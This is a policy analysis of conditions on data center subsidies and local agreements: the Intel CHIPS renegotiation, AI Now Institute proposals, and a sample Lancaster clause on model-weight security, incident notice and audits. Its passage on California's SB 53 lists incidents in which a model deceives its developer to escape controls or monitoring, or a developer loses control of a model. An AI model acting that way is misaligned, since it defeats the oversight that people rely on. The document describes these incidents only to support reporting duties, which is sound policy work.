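The Commerce Department awarded the chipmaker Intel up to $7.86 billion in November 2024, to be paid in stages as Intel met milestones. Intel had received $2.2 billion when the Trump administration renegotiated the deal in August 2025.

The government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion in existing funding. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the award, and $3.2 billion came from a separate program to make secure chips for the military. Intel announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion would end to give it "permanency of capital." The revised agreement also dropped the project milestones, and Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner than planned.

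Intel's revised agreement preserved the security condition better than the economic ones. It kept limits on expanding in countries of concern, including China, and on using the money for dividends and share buybacks. It is less clear what the government could recover if Intel broke these limits. Congress wrote repayment for breaking the expansion limits into the statute, so Commerce probably could not waive it by contract, but Intel's announcement did not distinguish that remedy from the clawback for missed construction targets.

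Taxpayers got shares in return, which the original award would not have given them. If Intel prospers, the stake could be worth far more than any clawback was likely to collect. But shares are a poor substitute for a clawback, which takes money from a company for breaking a promise. Intel could abandon a planned factory, save billions and see its share price rise.

Owning shares also gives the government a reason not to enforce the conditions that remain. If it forced Intel to repay $2.2 billion, it would bear about $218 million of the loss through its 9.9% stake. That is small compared with the recovery, but officials who have presented the stake as a good investment would also have to explain why they had reduced its value.

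### The AI Now Institute's proposal

The AI Now Institute wants Congress to attach binding conditions to all existing federal support for data centers, including grants, loans and tax breaks. The July 2025 executive order that revoked Biden's also directed the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for large data center projects, so the proposal would cover a growing amount of money.

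Its enforcement terms address many of the failures in the local cases. Clawbacks would be automatic and proportional, and officials would have a duty to enforce them, so an agency could not leave damages uncollected as New York's did. Officials would not accept a company's own statements as proof of compliance. They would check jobs against unemployment insurance records, for example, and electricity costs against audited utility bills. Companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners, and limits and penalties would apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, making them harder to avoid by using a project company.

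The conditions go well beyond those in the 2025 order. Data centers would need state and local approval, and they could not take state or local tax abatements or use oil, gas or nuclear power. No executive at a company that builds, finances or operates a subsidized data center could earn more than $5 million a year until Congress passed strong protections against data center harms.

None of these conditions covers the security of model weights, model testing or AI incidents. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, a separate proposal, comes closer. It would make the data centers publicly owned and bar researchers from using them for purposes such as weapons research, predictive policing or immigration enforcement. The government would also reimburse local authorities for all the property tax they lose. Congress can require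 federal sites to follow local rules, and the institute notes that Congress has already done so for air pollution.

One objection to the main proposal is that funding conditions bind only companies that want the funding. A company as rich as Microsoft could decline a federal loan. Federal tax breaks are harder to give up because, since 2025, companies can deduct the whole cost of servers in the year they buy them. Suppose a company would otherwise deduct $1 billion of servers evenly over five years. At the 21% corporate tax rate and 8% interest, deducting everything at once is worth about $29 million, roughly half of what Michigan's sales-tax exemption saves on the same purchase. A company buying $20 billion of servers would gain about $580 million. It might accept a security audit to keep the deduction, but it would be less likely to accept a ban on nuclear and gas power that delayed the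 whole campus by two years.

Automatic penalties also remove discretion that is sometimes useful. An agency might reasonably give a company another six months if a storm destroyed its transformers. Proportional repayment reduces this problem, and a narrow list of permitted excuses could address the rest, although Atlantic Yards shows how far a developer can stretch such a list.

The broadest objection is political. The administration wants to speed up data center construction and has already revoked much milder conditions. Combining security with pay caps, energy rules and limits on military research would add opponents with each condition. A short law that required only protection of model weights and access for federal evaluators would have a better chance of passing, and could attract officials who care about competition with China but dislike climate rules. The institute would presumably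 reply that such a law would do nothing for people who live beside data centers.

### What a town or state could copy

A landlord or funder can ask for things that no regulator has required. The 2025 order did this for AI when no federal law required companies to secure their model weights or cooperate on evaluations. States and towns also own land and give subsidies, though state and federal law may limit the terms they can attach.

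A government has the best opportunity to set terms when it leases land instead of selling it. Pima County and Mount Pleasant both sold their sites. A buyer may accept restrictions in the deed or a separate agreement, but a landlord has a continuing relationship with the tenant and can threaten to end the lease, although the threat has to be believable. New York is Tesla's landlord in Buffalo and has been cautious because it fears being left with an empty factory.

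Copying the federal security terms would be harder for a town. The 2025 order could leave its standards unspecified because NIST would write them, and CHIPS officials can ask intelligence agencies whether a Chinese research partner is dangerous. A town planning department has nobody who can tell whether a company's model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. It could require an outside audit and make the developer pay for it, as St. Louis does for noise, but it would still need someone who could choose the auditor and understand the report.

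Intel's original award was also nearly 400 times the $20 million in Lancaster, where the developers pay the city. A town in that position would need liquidated damages or control of a later permit to enforce a security term. A state with a large sales-tax exemption is better placed to enforce one. Michigan, for example, could in principle tie the clawback in its 2024 exemption to a security audit as well as to the 30-job requirement.

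Local governments might even be better able than the federal government to keep terms in place when leaders change. Trump could cancel the 2025 order on his own because no company had yet signed a lease under it. A signed contract is safer because both sides must agree to change it, but Intel readily agreed to remove the clawback it was subject to. A town that wants a security term to outlast its current council could require a public vote before anyone waives it, or give a second body, such as the state attorney general, the right to enforce it.

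## Whether a local agreement could carry AI safety conditions

No publicly known local agreement or state incentive for a data center includes a term on securing AI models, testing them or reporting AI incidents. The City of Lancaster's contract has none, although it describes the buildings as a home for "the latest artificial intelligence applications." Michigan's 2024 tax exemption and Pennsylvania's GRID standards have no such term either. Many of these contracts are not online, so a town could have agreed to a safety term without anyone outside noticing.

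St. Louis came closest to adopting AI safety conditions. The draft terms that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed would require the owner to name its tenants and would bar leases for "other undesirable business uses." The city might try to use that phrase against a company that sells surveillance software, but a court would probably read it as covering only businesses like cryptocurrency mining, which the same terms restrict.

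Residents have mostly asked for protection from harm to their homes and health. In upstate New York, one suggestion in the Town of Lysander's *Community Benefits Agreement Concerns from the committee members* (2026) is an escrow worth 20% of the value of nearby houses, to compensate owners whose property loses value. Another is an escrow for households whose wells become unusable.

Some opponents object to how the computers will be used. In Ypsilanti Township, residents have opposed a computing center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly because the laboratory designs nuclear weapons. The township has little bargaining power because Michigan universities are exempt from local zoning.

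The AI Now Institute raises a similar concern about surveillance. Amazon's cloud business sells computing to Palantir, a surveillance technology company that has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement since 2011, so a town that approves an Amazon data center may be helping Palantir. The institute wants governments to pass separate laws against harmful uses of AI alongside their data center rules, but it does not propose writing those bans into benefits agreements.

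### What an inspector could check at the building

The table sorts six possible safety conditions by what an inspector could learn at the data center.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and network security | guards, locks, access records, network design | copies of the same model at other sites |
| Names of tenants | leases | the tenants' own customers |
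| Notice of incidents | whether a notice arrived on time | incidents that nobody reports |
| Yearly independent audit | the auditor's certificate | anything the auditor did not test |
| Following a published safety framework | very little | how the company tests models and decides to release them |
| Limits on use | each tenant's line of business | what each program does |

Model security is the AI safety condition best suited to a local agreement because much of it is part of the building. The building's owner can make commitments about the doors, guards and cameras, but usually not about the servers and their software, because the tenant controls those.

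Tenant names are also easy to check. The AI Now Institute wants developers to name every company involved, including shell companies, operators and financiers, before a town approves anything. Officials in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it. But a cloud company may have thousands of constantly changing customers, so a town would have to limit its request to the large ones.

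A town could set that threshold by working out who could train a powerful model in the building. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The first Lancaster building will start at about 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole building would reach California's threshold in about six weeks:

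*10^26 ÷ (70,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days*

A customer using a tenth of the building's computers would need more than a year to train such a model. A duty to name every customer that rents at least a tenth of the computers for a month would therefore identify most companies able to train one there, although newer chips would shorten the training time. It would not identify a company that trained most of the model elsewhere. California counts all of a model's training, but records in Lancaster would cover only the training done there.

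A town would find it much harder to check whether an AI company follows its published safety framework. California requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow one. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. A town could require its tenants to follow their own frameworks, but the important decisions happen at the company's offices, and nothing in the data center would show whether the company had skipped a test. The company also writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

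Limits on how a data center is used have a similar problem, because the owner can see how much electricity a customer uses but usually can't tell drug research from weapons research. A town could more easily ban leases to a particular type of company. That would stop Palantir from renting a building, but it could still buy computing power from Amazon.

### A sample clause for Lancaster

If other laws require the owners under Lancaster's contract to notify a state agency or an emergency service of an emergency, the contract already requires them to tell the city's emergency management coordinator immediately as well. This would not cover most AI incidents, because California and New York require the company that trained the model to report, and the owners in Lancaster only own buildings.

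California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

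A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the local police.

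A company that rents computers in Lancaster may already have to file these reports. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it probably covers a model that runs in Pennsylvania for customers in New York. But Lancaster would not normally see the reports, because both states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents.

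A clause for Lancaster could close that gap:

1. **Tenants.** No company may train or store a frontier model in the building until it has accepted these terms in writing and agreed that the city can enforce them against it directly.
2. **Notice.** A company that reports a critical safety incident to California or New York must notify the city's emergency management coordinator the same day if the incident involved computers in the building. It must also report any theft of model weights from the building within 72 hours of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt.
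3. **Audit.** Each year an independent auditor, approved by the city and paid by the owner, tests the building's physical and network security against a published standard. The city receives a short certificate stating whether the building passed and when the owner will fix any serious fault.
4. **Damages.** The owner pays $50,000 for each day that a notice or certificate is late, up to $5 million a year. The city can draw this money from a $5 million letter of credit, which the owner must refill within ten business days.
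5. **Court orders.** The city can also ask a court to order a notice, an audit or repairs. Paying damages does not end the duty.

The rule on theft is necessary because California's definition requires death or injury. If hackers copied a model from Lancaster but had not yet used it, that part of the law would not require a report. Security audits are also meant to prevent theft, so the city would want to know about one before anyone got hurt.

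The clause makes the owner pay for a tenant's late notice because the city can most easily enforce it against the owner. The owner would have a reason to write the same duty into its lease and make the tenant repay any damages. CoreWeave would have to do the same with an AI company that rents its computers.

Lancaster's contract gives an owner at least 30 days to cure most breaches. If the clause were copied into it without other changes, an owner could hide a theft for a year, wait for the city to find out, and then avoid damages by sending the notice within a month. The clause would need to state that nobody can cure a late notice.

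The contract also makes the letters of credit the city's only remedy for the payments they secure. If the drafters added the new damages to one of those sections, the city could lose the right to a court order, so the fifth term keeps that right. Under another section, money is not an adequate remedy for a breach. An owner could cite that section against the damages of $50,000 a day unless the new clause made an exception.

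The list of events that excuse delay includes "enemy or hostile government actions." If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the owner could argue that the deadline for reporting the theft was suspended. That excuse makes sense for construction but would defeat much of the purpose of a security clause.

Documents that the owners deliver under the contract are public records unless an exception applies, such as one for security or confidential business information. An AI company would therefore worry about disclosing its weaknesses in incident notices. Limiting each notice to the date, the type of incident and any danger to people nearby would reduce that risk and still give the emergency coordinator enough information to respond.

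### The penalty against the building's revenue

The damages should be large enough to influence the company but not so large that a court rejects them as a penalty. At the Saline campus's cost of about $31 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt building, including its chips, would cost about $3.1 billion. To recover that over five years at 8% interest, the tenant would need about $770 million a year in revenue, or $2.1 million a day, plus enough to cover electricity and staff.

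| Payment | Amount | Time for the tenant to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One day's delay under the sample clause | $50,000 | 34 minutes |
| California's maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | 11 hours |
| New York's maximum for each later violation | $3 million | 34 hours |
| Yearly limit under the sample clause | $5 million | 57 hours |

These sums are tiny for the tenant and somewhat larger for the owner, who receives only rent. If the rent were a fifth of the tenant's revenue, $5 million would be about 3% of a year's rent.

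The damages clause would probably work for audits. If an audit costs $500,000, an owner who skips it would owe that much in damages after ten days. The clause is much weaker against a cover-up, because a company that expected to lose a $500 million contract if customers learned of a theft would not disclose the theft to avoid a $5 million payment. The damages also would not push an owner to fix a fault that costs $20 million to repair, so the city would have to ask a court to order the repair. A judge should find that easier than closing the data center.

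Lancaster could not solve this by charging $5 million a day, because the sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the city's own loss. A late certificate causes the city little loss beyond staff time and some added risk, so even $50,000 a day might be hard to justify. That limit doesn't apply to the two states, which set their fines by law, but they chose low fines.

### Local authority and the limits on permit demands

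A city needs authority from its state before it can agree to AI safety conditions. Zoning laws let a city control how people use land, which clearly covers noise and traffic but less clearly what an AI model does. Local governments have regulated some uses of AI to protect their residents. Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco, for example, have banned landlords from using algorithms to fix rents, according to the AI Now Institute. A city would find it harder to show that the theft of a model is a local matter.

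The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution sets another limit. It requires compensation when a government takes private property, and the Supreme Court has used it to restrict what officials can demand in exchange for a permit.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency was concerned that the larger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The court ruled that a path along the beach would not address that concern, and that a condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also limited how much a government can demand. An Oregon city wanted a store owner to give up land for flood control and a bicycle path before expanding the store, and the court required "rough proportionality"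 between such a demand and the project's impact.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money. It also let a landowner sue after refusing a demand and being denied the permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the court ruled that the tests can apply even when a legislature sets the condition for a whole class of projects. The case concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a manufactured home.

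A noise limit passes these tests easily. Notice to the emergency coordinator should pass too, because sabotage or an attack on the building could endanger people nearby. A $5 million letter of credit against the theft of model weights would be harder to justify, because Lancaster would have to connect its demand to the building's effect on Lancaster, and a stolen model could harm people anywhere. A duty only to report, or a ban on certain uses, might avoid the tests altogether because it takes neither land nor money, though the law on that point is less settled.

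A developer that freely signs a contract and takes its benefits has much weaker grounds to challenge it. In *Leroy Land Development v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply *Nollan* to terms that a developer had accepted in a settlement. Similar reasoning may protect Lancaster's contract, since both sides state that it is unconnected to any permit. A development agreement is also easier to defend if the developer gets something it had no right to, such as the frozen rules in Frederick County's draft.

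After *Koontz*, a city can't call an agreement voluntary while refusing a permit to anyone who won't sign. The AI Now Institute recommends that a city reject projects that haven't gone through a CBA process, if the affected residents want that requirement. This requirement would help residents get terms on noise and water, which are obviously connected to the project, but it would also expose any AI safety terms to the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests. Columbia Law School warns more generally that the risk of a takings claim may limit the terms a city can include.

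### State and federal preemption

A state can forbid its towns from regulating AI safety. California's SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk, so local governments there can't pass their own version of it.

A contract might fall outside that rule because the act refers to ordinances, regulations and other laws. But California requires a city to approve a development agreement by ordinance, so a developer could argue that a safety term in the agreement is a local law. A lease of city land or a private agreement with a residents' coalition would be legally safer. A term that required a security audit of every large data center would also be safer, since it would not be specifically about frontier developers. The sample clause applies only to companies with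 frontier models, so a California city would need to rewrite it.

California's rule does not apply in Pennsylvania, but other states restrict local governments in different ways. When West Virginia barred all local limits on data centers, its legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. The law would prevent a town from requiring an audit, even if the town cited the same threat of cyberattacks as its reason.

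President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws created a task force to challenge some of those laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law or a city's contract. The order exempted state laws on data center infrastructure from the proposed federal law, except for general permitting reforms. The administration later published a framework asking Congress to act, but no such federal law was known by early December 2026.

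The infrastructure exemption would protect a noise limit much better than a safety clause. A rule about guards and locks might count as infrastructure, but a duty to report that a model deceived its developer looks like AI regulation. The order also directs federal agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws," and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that The Regulatory Review cites, notes that data center laws are not exempt from that threat. A state that added safety terms to its tax exemption would probably risk more than a town that put them in one contract.

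### Cities as landlords and buyers

If Congress overrides local AI laws, a city might still keep some contract terms by arguing that it acted as a property owner or customer. Under the market-participant doctrine, federal preemption of local regulation generally does not stop a government from making the kind of deal a private company could make.

In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency paying for the harbor's cleanup required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes. Nonunion contractors objected that federal labor law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court upheld it because the agency was managing its own project, as a private owner might. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had violated federal labor law three times in five years. The Court struck down the rule because it punished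 companies for conduct unrelated to what the state was buying.

A city that leases land for a data center could rely on *Boston Harbor* to require guards, audits and notice of incidents in that building. Like any landlord, the city has an interest in knowing whether its property is a target. A rule against leasing to companies that have ever broken their own safety frameworks would look more like Wisconsin's.

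A tax break or grant is a weaker basis. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the court struck down parts of a California law that barred companies from using state grants to influence union organizing, because California was making labor policy rather than buying something. A permit is weaker still. Los Angeles refused to renew a taxi company's franchise unless it settled a strike, and the court ruled in 1986 that federal labor law did not allow this.

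Lancaster would therefore have difficulty using the doctrine. It sold the developers no land and says it gave them no tax break. Its main concession was an exemption from new zoning rules, which only a government can offer. Pima County had a better chance to use the doctrine when it sold the land for Project Blue. However, these court cases are all about labor law, and Congress could write an AI statute that explicitly covers contracts.

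Limits on military or immigration work would face a further objection, because states and cities can't control federal operations. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centers for that reason. A company's voluntary promise to a town not to do such work would be different, but the federal government might still sue if the promise disrupted a federal contract. California's SB 53 avoids this conflict by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

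### Expertise, absent companies and work that can move

Even if a clause is lawful, someone has to enforce it. Columbia Law School considers a lack of money and staff the most significant practical problem for local governments that sign CBAs. Even with an outside auditor, the city has to choose a security standard. Common certificates such as ISO 27001 show that a company has a system for managing security, but not that the system would stop a foreign intelligence service.

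New York's final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A local contract that borrowed from the act and added a yearly audit would go beyond state law. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, proposes independent annual audits and escalating penalties in its principles for data center agreements, and a town could have those auditors check security too. Sharing one auditor among 20 towns would take much less effort per town than having each town find its own.

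The companies that know most about the models usually don't sign local agreements. Middlesex Township's *Letter Agreement* (2026), also in Pennsylvania, is with a development company, Carlisle Development Partners. In Lancaster, CoreWeave was already the named tenant when the council voted, so the owners would presumably have needed its consent to add security terms to its lease. The Harrisburg Pike building had no tenant yet. If the contract had required security terms in any future lease there, an AI company would have had to accept them or rent elsewhere.

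An AI company can also keep the building and move the work that the clause covers. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send them to another data center in under three minutes. If the company has spare computers there, it can run the model under easier terms and use Lancaster for something else. The city would keep its $20 million, but the clause would not make anyone safer.

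Training is harder to move because it can tie up tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks. A company still chooses where to start a training run, so a strict clause could change where it trains more than how it behaves. But spare computing capacity is expensive, and a company wouldn't move a large run just to avoid sending a town a copy of a report it already had to write. A clause is most likely to work if complying costs the company less than moving.

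Physical security is a partial exception. Guards and locks protect whatever is in the building, even if the company has moved its most powerful model elsewhere. But a thief needs only one copy of a model, and there may be copies in a dozen other data centers with weaker protection.

### Arguments over whether towns should try

One argument for a local clause is that local police and firefighters would be among the first to respond to sabotage or an attack on a data center. In Lancaster, the owners already have to train them for free on the site's emergency procedures. It is reasonable for the city to also know who is using the building and whether someone has broken in. Opponents could accept this and still object that it justifies only an emergency plan and notice to the city, since a fire chief does not need to know how a company tests its models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

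Supporters can also argue that contracts work where legislatures have not acted. A town can sign one in months, and other towns can copy it. But the institutions best placed to make this argument are not making it. The AI Now Institute's *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers* ranks local measures from strongest to weakest and puts community benefits agreements last. It assigns regulating AI technology itself to states and limits local AI rules to matters such as a government's own use and purchase of AI. A contract also covers only one site, while a state law can cover a company's models wherever they run.

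Residents have a serious objection to the cost of audits. An annual audit at $500,000 for 20 years is equivalent to about $4.9 million today at 8% interest, nearly a quarter of Lancaster's $20 million package. If developers will only spend a fixed amount, the audit money would come out of job training, clean energy or quieter equipment, and people in Lancaster would be paying for a benefit mostly for people elsewhere. Supporters could ask only for tenant names and copies of incident reports, which cost almost nothing. They could also ask the state to pay for audits, since the whole state would benefit.

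AI companies would probably object that they can't follow a hundred local definitions of an incident. This would be a good argument against towns writing their own definitions, but a much weaker one against a clause that copies state law and requires the same notice at the same time. The extra duty to report stolen weights would still be new, but a town could drop it if necessary to get the rest.

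Telling towns anything also creates a security risk. A small city's email system is an easier target than an AI company's, and a detailed audit report would show a hacker where to look. The sample clause therefore gives the city only a short certificate, but officials could not judge from it whether the auditor had done a good job. A state agency with the right staff could read the full report and tell the city whether it raises concerns.

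A weak clause might do harm if a company used it to argue that legislators did not need to act. Towns can reduce that risk by stating in the contract that its terms do not replace any other law, though a lobbyist could still cite the contract.
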